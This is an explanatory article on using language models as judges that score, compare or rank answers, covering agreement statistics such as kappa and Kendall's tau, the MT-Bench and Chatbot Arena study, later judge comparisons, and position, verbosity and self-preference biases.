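# Language models as judges that rank whole lists of answers: agreement with human raters and known biases

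## What it means for a language model to rank answers

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates answers written by other models or by people. A researcher gives it a prompt, one or more answers and an instruction about what to look for, and the model returns a score, a choice or a ranking. Developers use these outputs to compare models, label data and supply the reward signal when they train a new model. Some researchers show the judge all the answers to a prompt at once, ask it to rank them from best to worst, and treat the ranking as if people had produced it.

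### Preference in place of a correct answer

An arithmetic problem has one right answer, and a program passes or fails its tests, but a request for a condolence letter or for advice on lending money to a brother has no single right answer. Two good replies may share very few words, and no one can write a formula that reliably scores good replies highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models with human judgements, presents preferences as the substitute for an answer key or formula. Preferences work because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

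Human preference data typically come from a person reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one, sometimes on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare answers from different models without knowing which model wrote each one. Visitors had cast 250,000 votes by February 2026. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

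Human judges are slow and expensive, especially when the subject requires expertise. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers spent 242 hours judging answers to 30 legal tasks. At the rates the researchers assumed, that time was worth about $48,500. A typical comparison of two answers took a lawyer 1.9 minutes. Ordinary online workers cost much less, but models cost even less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. In September 2026, for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch gave three lower-priced models 5,003 questions, each about how one answer fared on one criterion. They paid between $0.37 and about $4.10 per 1,000 verdicts, and the runs took from 14 minutes to an hour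 and three quarters.

None of this helps if the model's judgments differ from those of the people it replaces. Much of the early support for the practice came from Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters about as often as the voters agreed with one another. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that adoption has since grown faster than the evidence for it.

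### Scores, pairs and lists

Suppose three models reply to the prompt "A friend has asked what I think of her first novel. I found it dull. What should I say?"

- Answer A: "Say you loved it. The book is finished, and the truth will only hurt her."
- Answer B: "Tell her which chapters held you and where your attention went, and ask what kind of comment she wants."
- Answer C: "Say you have not had time to read it yet."

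In pointwise scoring the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison it sees two answers and says which is better, or declares a tie. In listwise ranking it sees all the answers at once and orders them. With invented verdicts, the three formats look like this:

| Format | What one call contains | What the judge returns | Calls for N answers | Calls for 7 answers |
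|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring, 1 to 10 | the prompt and one answer | A: 4, B: 9, C: 4 | N | 7 |
| Pairwise comparison, both orders | the prompt and two answers | B over A, B over C, A and C tie | N(N−1) | 42 |
| Listwise ranking | the prompt and every answer | B, A, C | 1 | 1 |

N answers form N(N−1)/2 different pairs, so comparing seven answers in pairs takes 21 calls to the judge. Researchers commonly show each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, because a judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first (position bias). That doubles the number of calls to 42, and each answer appears in 12 of them.

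Ranking a whole list takes one call to the model, though a longer one than comparing a pair. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) measured the difference on an engineering task with 15 items to rank. Comparing every pair once took 105 calls, 2,545 seconds and $0.47, while ranking all the items in a single list took 98 seconds and $0.02. This cut both time and money about 25-fold, not 105-fold, because the single call had to include all 15 items.

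A judge that scores answers can also give two of them the same score, which a strict list doesn't allow. Ties are common on coarse scales. When Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 9, its most likely scores for the two answers in a pair were equal 17% of the time. In the example above, the judge scored A and C equally but had to put one of them last, and a reader can't tell from the list that they were tied.

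Comparing answers in pairs can also produce a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such a loop violates transitivity, the property that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. *Tuna* (2023), an early project that used GPT-4 to rank four answers at a time, cites the risk of loops and the price of six calls instead of one as reasons for choosing lists. But a list has no loops only because its format forces the judge to write down some order, even if the judge's preferences are circular.

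### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to overrate, because two raters who ignore the answers will still agree some of the time. If each tosses a coin to pick the first or second answer, they agree on half the comparisons. If each picks at random but chooses the first answer 90% of the time, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This rate of agreement by chance is the chance baseline, and it depends on how often each rater gives each verdict.

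Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An observed rate of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement is 50%, but only 0.17 if it is 82%. Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites one study in which the judge and experts agreed on 80% of cases with a kappa of 0.59.

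Raw agreement and kappa can each mislead when read without the other. When nearly every item gets the same rating, the agreement expected by chance is close to the observed agreement, so a few disagreements can change kappa sharply. Two annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), who rated summaries of court rulings, gave almost only fours and fives. Their marks for form were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet their weighted kappa was −0.11.

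Because people disagree among themselves, a model's agreement with human raters is usually compared with human-human agreement, the rate at which two people agree. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and the model GPT-4.1 rated the same 100 answers on a five-point scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement. The students gave the same rating 56% of the time (κ = 0.43). GPT-4.1 matched one student on 80% of answers and the other on 62%, so it agreed with each student more often than they agreed with each other.

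The standard measure of agreement between whole rankings is Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. If a reader ranks four answers A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, D, B, the two rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two (B and C, B and D), so tau is 4/6 − 2/6, or about 0.33.

| Pair | Reader prefers | Judge prefers | Same order? |
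|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | yes |
| A and C | A | A | yes |
| A and D | A | A | yes |
| B and C | B | C | no |
| B and D | B | D | no |
| C and D | C | C | yes |

The reader and the judge agree on four of the six pairs, an agreement rate of 67%. Tau is 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for a complete reversal, and averages 0 for unrelated rankings. When neither ranking has ties, tau equals twice the agreement rate minus one. Kappa with a baseline of 50% gives the same value.

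Tau gives every pair equal weight, so a second judge that ranked the answers B, A, D, C would also score 0.33 against this reader, despite picking a different winner. One short list is weak evidence. Nine of the 24 possible orders of four answers reach a tau of 0.33 or better, so a random order would do at least as well as this judge more than a third of the time. Researchers therefore average over many prompts.

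### Three things a judge may stand in for

An agreement figure also depends on what the raters were trying to judge. Often the aim is to predict what a reader likes, and readers may differ on that without anyone being mistaken. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each answer to a set of open-ended prompts because such prompts may have several equally valid answers.

A judge may instead have to decide whether an answer obeys a written principle. Whether the judge likes the answer then doesn't matter, and a rater can defend a verdict by citing the principle. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models' responses respect the norms of research integrity. Three people and two LLM judges applied the same decision rules to 1,000 responses, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of the three people on 90.8% of the valid cases (κ = 0.857).

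When a question has a correct answer, the judge's task may be to find it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives judges a right and a wrong option from multiple-choice exam questions, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) has them grade a student's solution against a reference answer. In such cases the judge can be checked against an answer key, so a judge that picks an appealing wrong answer has made an error even if most readers would have picked it too.

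A judge's success at one of these tasks does not reliably predict its success at another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several collections of answers. Measured by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness. Preferences can also disagree with scores based on written criteria. In a study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers judged answers that a model had written to three intended levels of quality. They compared pairs of answers on some tasks and scored answers against expert-written criteria on others. Rankings built from their comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings built from their scores had a correlation of only 0.150. Some of that difference may reflect a preference for longer answers,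 since the researchers estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with those answers being longer.

A normative prompt, a question about what ought to be done or valued, has no single correct answer. A judge can still rank replies by preference or by how well they follow a principle, and the wording of the instruction largely determines which. A judge asked "Which reply to the novelist's friend is better?" has to give a preference, while one asked "Which reply best follows the rule that one should be honest without being cruel?" has to interpret the rule. A person could sensibly rank the same replies differently in the two cases, so a judge's agreement with people on one question doesn't establish that it agrees with them on the other.

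### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability is how consistently a judge ranks the same answers each time it is given them. Validity here means how closely its rankings match those of the people it replaces. Chehbouni and colleagues take the distinction from the social sciences, where random error makes a measurement unreliable and systematic error makes it invalid. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is repeatable but not valid.

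*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both consistency and agreement with human raters on the same material. Nine people and two small models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times. One model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human average and were 23 points too high. Human disagreement cannot explain this, because the nine raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The experiment used a weak judge and very weak answers, so its figures don't predict how a leading model would perform, but they show that a judge can be highly consistent and still agree poorly with people. Norman and colleagues found that a larger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also almost perfectly consistent, yet it noticeably favoured answers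 in one position.

Kendall's tau between two rankings from the same judge measures how consistently it orders a whole list. In *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025), a model ranked the five features of a data set 20 times by how interesting they were. Tau between runs averaged 0.615 when the model wrote the whole list directly and 0.854 when the researchers assembled the order from pairwise comparisons. The exact values may differ for answers to a prompt. But someone who asks for a list only once can't tell how much of the order would stay the same if they asked again.

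Asking several models does not remove the problem, since they may share the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with human labels on seven sets of graded ratings, and in every set the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports the same pattern for analyses of human rights cases. When rating comprehensiveness, three LLM judges reached 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that can handle more than two raters, while three human annotators reached 0.09. Each judge correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The low agreement among the humans may partly explain this, because it makes their average a noisy standard.

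A validity test is only as good as the human verdicts it uses and the match between the raters' task and the model's. Chehbouni and colleagues found frequent mismatches in studies that use SummEval, a popular collection of rated news summaries. The original raters assessed five summaries side by side, but the later studies had the model score one at a time or compare two, often with a different scale and definition of fluency.

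## GPT-4 against human voters on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and the figures since

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 6,000 human votes and found that GPT-4 agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. They reported agreement of over 80%, excluding ties, but the votes compared pairs of chatbot answers rather than whole lists.

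"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" sought to measure what users like in a chatbot, because exams with answer keys barely measured it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on user conversations, scored 52.1. When GPT-4 marked the two models' open-ended answers out of 10, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and Vicuna-13B averaged 6.39.

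### Questions, voters and judge

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three smaller open models (Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B).

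The researchers collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who were each paid $20 for judging 20 questions. Each rater saw two anonymous answers and chose one or declared a tie, first for the opening question and then for the follow-up. Raters could skip up to five questions, and for some maths and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution. Their instructions closely followed GPT-4's, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly.

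The other votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them, all on single-turn conversations. Arena voters are unpaid and judge answers to their own questions. Only one person votes on each conversation, so the Arena data can't show how often two people agree.

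The researchers gave GPT-4 a question and two answers, and asked it to choose the answer that better followed the user's instructions and answered the question. They told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to explain its choice briefly before giving a verdict. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and they recorded any other result as a tie.

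### Agreement with ties and without them

Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement in two ways. Setup S1 keeps all votes, including ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap. With three possible verdicts, two raters choosing at random would agree 33% of the time. Setup S2 keeps only comparisons in which both raters picked a winner, so random raters would agree 50% of the time.

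The corrected figures below use the kappa formula with those two baselines. They are approximate, because a true kappa would use how often each rater gave each verdict.

| Who is compared | S1 agreement (votes) | S1 corrected | S2 agreement (votes) | S2 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench first turn | 66% (1,343) | 0.49 | 85% (859) | 0.70 |
| Two people, MT-Bench first turn | 63% (721) | 0.45 | 81% (479) | 0.62 |
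| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench second turn | 66% (1,325) | 0.49 | 85% (864) | 0.70 |
| Two people, MT-Bench second turn | 67% (707) | 0.51 | 82% (474) | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 64% (3,066) | 0.46 | 87% (1,944) | 0.74 |

On the first turn, moving from S1 to S2 removes 484 of 1,343 votes, or 36%. The counts imply that GPT-4 and the human rater both recorded a tie in only about a third of the removed cases, so they often disagreed about which answers were too close to call.

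GPT-4 still agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In three of the four MT-Bench comparisons, it agreed with a person slightly more often than two people agreed. It did so slightly less often in the fourth, which covered the second turn with ties included. With ties included, both rates are about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is much less impressive than "over 80%" suggests.

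Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look nearly as good as strong ones. On the Arena votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 gave inconsistent verdicts or declared ties so often that only about half of their comparisons remained in the set without ties. Vicuna-13B, trained on 20,000 Arena votes to act as a judge, reached 85.5% without ties but only 56.8% with them.

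A strict ranking allows no ties, so the judge also has to order the close pairs that S2 leaves out. The 85% figure is therefore higher than the agreement to expect from a strict ranking, even if the judge ranks lists as well as it compares pairs.

The human-human figure may also be too low a standard, as Zheng and colleagues point out in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees (33%), but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%). So a judge can exceed the human-human rate by siding with the majority.

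To allow for this, the researchers measured how often individuals agreed with the majority vote and took that rate as GPT-4's upper limit. On the first turn, people agreed with the majority 81% of the time with ties included and 90% without. GPT-4 agreed with individual people 66% and 85% of the time, which is 15 and 5 points below the limit. The limit is somewhat too high because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested judges on summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, and found that when raters disagree, pooling their labels often makes a judge appear to match or surpass people.

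### Easy pairs, close pairs and second thoughts

GPT-4 agreed with people more often when the two models that wrote the answers had a larger gap in win rate. When Zheng and colleagues plotted agreement on non-tied votes for each pair of models, it rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

The 85% average thus reflects the wide range in quality among the study's six models. GPT-4's average scores ran from 2.61 out of 10 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for its own answers, so many of the pairs must have been easy to judge. The same spread helps explain why the models' overall win rates were similar whether people or GPT-4 judged them. Among several leading models of similar quality, agreement is likely to be nearer 70%, even with an equally good judge.

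When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers also showed the rater GPT-4's verdict and explanation. The rater could call the verdict wrong, call it reasonable but keep the original vote, or call it reasonable and change the vote. Raters found the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. In one example, the user had asked for headlines about bio-energy that handled its ethical dilemmas carefully, and GPT-4's explanation was that only one of the two answers mentioned those dilemmas.

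Some of the disagreement therefore came from details that raters had missed, or from cases where both choices were defensible. The test can't show that GPT-4 was right when raters changed their votes. The researchers didn't show anyone an argument for the opposite verdict or challenge the raters who already agreed with GPT-4. A fluent explanation might have changed some of their votes too.

### Tests for bias

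To test for position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each first-turn question, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. This was a hard test because the two answers were often so similar that even people might struggle to choose between them. To test for verbosity bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

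| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Preferred the padded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |

All three judges leaned towards the first answer, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Part of Claude-v1's preference was for the label "Assistant A", and its consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants. GPT-4's consistency fell to 51.2% when the prompt asked for two scores instead of a choice, and rose to 77.5% when the prompt included three worked examples. The examples did little to change how often GPT-4 agreed with people.

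Position mattered most on questions with no correct answer. The verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped for 86% of maths and coding questions, 78% of extraction questions and 76% of reasoning questions. The figure was 44% for science and technology, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities, where verdicts favoured the first answer in 60% of cases. Consistency was also higher when the models differed more in quality. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

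A normative prompt put to several good models also has no answer key and draws answers of similar quality. If the pattern carries over, order would affect the verdict on such prompts far more often than the 65% average suggests. Zheng and colleagues judged each pair in both orders before calculating agreement, which turns most of these cases into ties. Position can still affect MT-Bench results. When *OSCAR* (2026) adjusted LLM verdicts for position, a different model came first.

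The padded lists fooled GPT-4 in only two of 23 cases, while each of the other judges was fooled in 21. This suggests that GPT-4 can resist crude repetition, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 would prefer a longer answer that sounded more thorough. GPT-4 had also written the padding itself.

The researchers concluded that they had too little data to determine whether LLM judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers noted that a controlled test is hard because rewriting an answer in another model's style may change its quality. Arena (2026), the organisation that grew out of Chatbot Arena, had more data and reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people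 do.

GPT-4 also made mistakes when it graded maths, including on problems it could solve. One question asks for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the right total, $280, when asked directly. When it had to judge answers of $115 and $295, it correctly wrote out the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 but, influenced by the second answer, gave the result as $295 and declared that answer correct.

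The researchers had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6, although it sometimes copied an error from the answers into its own working. Having it solve the problem separately and then giving it that solution as a reference reduced the failures to 3. This remedy isn't available for normative prompts. Maths was also one of the two categories where GPT-4's verdicts changed least with the order of the answers, so consistent verdicts were not evidence of accuracy.

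### What the study did not test

Zheng and colleagues tested pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring, and never asked GPT-4 to rank more than two models' answers at once. Scoring agreed with human voters almost as well as pairwise comparison did. When the researchers converted GPT-4's scores into pairwise verdicts, these matched 85% of non-tied first-turn human votes, the same share as direct comparison. With ties included, agreement fell to 60%, partly because two answers often got the same score.

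"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" says that it "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety". It also notes that its single overall verdict combines several qualities, such as accuracy, relevance and creativity. The researchers expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a different prompt, but offered no evidence. None of the MT-Bench categories is devoted to moral dilemmas or political disputes. The study therefore supports using GPT-4 to predict which of two answers a chatbot user will find more helpful, but does not establish whether GPT-4 can replace human judges on normative prompts.

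### Newer judges on old and new votes

Agreement on the MT-Bench votes has changed little as models have improved. Norman and colleagues gave 2,391 of these comparisons to 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. After they dropped the comparisons people had called ties, agreement ranged from 78.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This count is stricter than S2 because it keeps comparisons that only the judge called a tie. The kappas range from 0.38 to 0.51, which is too low to match these rates, so they apparently include the ties. GPT-4's corrected figure of 0.49 from 2023 would be near the top of that range, although the two calculations are not identical.

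*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) included ties when measuring how often five judges from 2024 and 2025 agreed with a sample of 400 MT-Bench votes. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, 71.0% (κ = 0.549), with a prompt that combined written criteria, step-by-step reasoning and both answer orders. The margin of error was about five points, so this may not be a real improvement on GPT-4's 66%. Judges also have limited room to improve on these votes, because the people who cast them disagreed so often.

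Agreement is lower on newer votes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent judges re-evaluate 4,000 Arena comparisons from 2025 between nine systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They used only comparisons where the voter chose a winner, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. Kappa ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, with a median of 0.22.

Some of this drop is due to the method, since a judge that declared a tie could never match the voter. But if people chose the left and right answers about equally often, the kappas imply that, when judges picked a winner, the best one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched the voter only about 70% of the time and the median judge about 64%. GPT-4's agreement on the 2023 Arena votes was 87%. The nine systems were much closer in quality than the models in the 2023 sample, and the 2023 study also found agreement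 of about 70% on closely matched pairs.

More capable judges did not do better. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.20, while the much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.27. GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning turned off, scored lowest at 0.05. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this.

A single vote is also a noisy standard. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either the judges share preferences that voters lack, or many individual votes are close to arbitrary, and it is impossible to tell which from one vote per comparison. Individual quirks average out when whole systems are compared. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each picked the same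 winner as the voters in 22 of the 23 matchups with a clear human preference, while GPT-6 Luna did so in only seven.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a dataset of 27,734 entries that excludes prompts requiring a correct answer, but it still consists of general requests rather than questions about values. Three recent judges typically agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. Their agreement with people was similar to the 2023 rate for closely matched models.

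### Judging against a reference answer

Agreement is much higher when everyone can see the right answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions about encyclopedia articles, technical documents and company files. Three people and each judge compared every answer with a reference and scored it 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (fully right). The researchers averaged two scores from each judge for every answer, one with the reference shown first and one with the answer shown first.

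The human raters had university degrees and experience with this kind of work. They studied model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy on a trial of 350 tasks before they could continue. Their average kappa with one another was 0.801, compared with a corrected figure of about 0.45 for two people on the first turn of MT-Bench. The training and the reference answers made the ratings depend much less on personal taste.

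Han and colleagues first required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge's scores and the average human score, and 36 of the 54 judges passed. A judge can pass this test by ordering answers correctly even if it scores them all too low. In the researchers' example, a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45.

The next test placed each judge in a group with the three people and asked whether its agreement would stand out. The researchers calculated kappa for every pair of raters and expressed the gap between the judge's average and the human average in standard deviations:

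z = (κ of the judge − mean κ of the people) / standard deviation of the people's κ

A judge counted as "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and 23 judges met this standard. Another four scored above 1, so they agreed with people unusually often even by human standards. The standard deviation is a rough estimate because three people form only three pairs, so a judge just below the range is not clearly worse than one just inside it.

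Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had the highest kappa, at 0.813. GPT-4.5 reached 0.806 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.792. GPT-4 (0.723), GPT-4o (0.728) and GPT-5-chat (0.720) fell below the human range. GPT-4 had matched people on MT-Bench but did not here, where the people were far more consistent, so a claim of "human-level" agreement depends as much on the human raters as on the model.

Han and colleagues give two possible reasons why four judges had unusually high agreement. These models may identify the right score more reliably than any one person, or they may ignore subtleties that cause people to disagree for good reason. The data don't show which explanation is correct. The researchers suggest that judges with human-like variation may be better for ethical assessment, where the range of opinion matters. But a judge that returns one verdict per answer can't show that range, even if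 its verdict is typical.

### Users with their own data and questions

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied longer and more demanding answers. Users upload a dataset to its website and describe the analysis they want, and two unnamed models each carry out the whole analysis. The reports average 13 pages and come with charts, code and other files. The user must then choose one, and ties are not allowed. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

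Three recent models judged 500 of these comparisons in the same blind format. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. Chance agreement is about 50%, so chance-corrected agreement is 0.32 to 0.34. These rates can't fairly be compared with the 85% from MT-Bench, because votes without a tie option include all the close calls. Each comparison also had only one voter, so there is no way to tell how often a second user would have agreed.

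The three judges disagreed with users in similar ways. The table shows how often judges and users chose the report with more of a given feature, excluding pairs with equal amounts.

| Chosen report had | Users | Average of three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
| more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| a shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
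| more generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| more tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

In a tool call, the model runs code or uses another program, so a high count suggests more checking and computation. Users favoured reports with more charts and pages, while judges preferred signs of work behind the report. Users chose the report with more words only 2.9 points more often than the judges did, so word count does not explain the gap. The judges' written explanations emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

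The judges and users differed most in 37 comparisons where the judges thought one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users chose it in 41%. In one analysis of survival data, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges preferred the other. Two of the judges said it handled incomplete observations properly and did not treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

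No independent statistician checked the judges' decisions about which report was more correct, so it isn't clear that the judges were right and the users were distracted by pictures. Users also knew what they wanted from their own data, and a clear chart may have served them better than another diagnostic test. As predictions of what users would choose, the judges' decisions were wrong in about a third of cases. But user votes are a poor measure of which analysis is sounder, and on that question disagreeing with them may even count in a judge's favour.

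The disagreements also changed the order of the models. Sun and colleagues ranked all 12 models from the 500 human votes and from each judge's votes. The rank correlation with the human order was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna, where 1 means identical orders. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because 500 comparisons spread over 66 pairs of models average fewer than eight per pair. More votes would reduce the noise but not remove any consistent difference between the judges' and users' preferences.

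## Scores, pairs and lists compared on the same answers

Most of the evidence on how well LLM judges match people comes from pairs of answers. It applies to lists only if a judge that ranks six answers at once orders any two of them about as well as it would if shown only those two. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o the same MT-Bench answers one at a time, in pairs and in lists. Its rankings of lists matched human votes about as well as its choices between pairs did, and better than its single scores. Other studies found a smaller advantage over scores, and signs that comparing answers makes a judge more sensitive to style.

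### Two ways to ask for a list

Wang and colleagues wrote two prompts that give GPT-4o a conversation and all the answers to it, in random order and labelled with letters. Both instruct it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and ethicality, and to ignore length and order. Neither requires an explanation. The first prompt also lists every possible pair of answers. GPT-4o has to name the better answer in each pair, or mark a tie, and then use those verdicts to rank all the answers. With the second prompt, it ranks the answers straight away.

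The human votes were about pairs, so the researchers converted each ranked list into pairs. The order B, A, C means B beats A, B beats C and A beats C. A list of six answers gives 15 verdicts. A verdict earned one point if it matched the human choice, half a point if it was a tie and nothing if it was wrong.

The test compared all three formats on the same 1,132 pairs, in which every human vote had gone to the same answer. This left out 682 of the 1,814 available pairs, including every tie and every disagreement, so the test probably covers the easier cases. Only 961 of the 1,814 pairs had more than one vote, so at least 171 of the 1,132 "unanimous" human verdicts came from a single person.

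Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give. The usual practice is to take the most likely score, the mode. Wang and colleagues also compared this with the mean, which weights each score by its probability. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The answers tie on the mode, which is 7 for both, but A wins on the mean, 7.4 to 6.6.

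The same idea works for lists, because the model assigns a probability to each letter at each place in the order. Say that for first place it gives A 50%, B 30% and C 20%, and writes A. The preference for A over B is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63, and the preference for A over C is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. B and C are both still unranked when the model fills second place, so the preference for B over C is the average of B's share at first place and its share at second. At first place, B's share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If B has 90% and C has 10% at second place, B's share there is 0.9, and the average is 0.75.

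### What the formats achieved

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the MT-Bench pairs. A range shows the results with and without a short written explanation before the verdict.

| What GPT-4o does | Accuracy using the mode | Accuracy using the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each answer alone, 1 to 9 | 80.5–81.9% | 83.2–83.6% |
| Scores two answers together, 1 to 9 | 86.2–86.5% | 86.3–86.8% |
| Chooses between two answers | 85.6–86.3% | 85.9–87.3% |
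| Judges every pair, then writes a list | 83.7% | 83.5% |
| Writes the list directly | 86.8% | 85.9% |

With 1,132 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the direct list and the pairs are effectively tied. The judge read each list once, in one random order, while each pairwise result combined two readings with the answers swapped. For six answers, a direct list took one call to the judge instead of 30.

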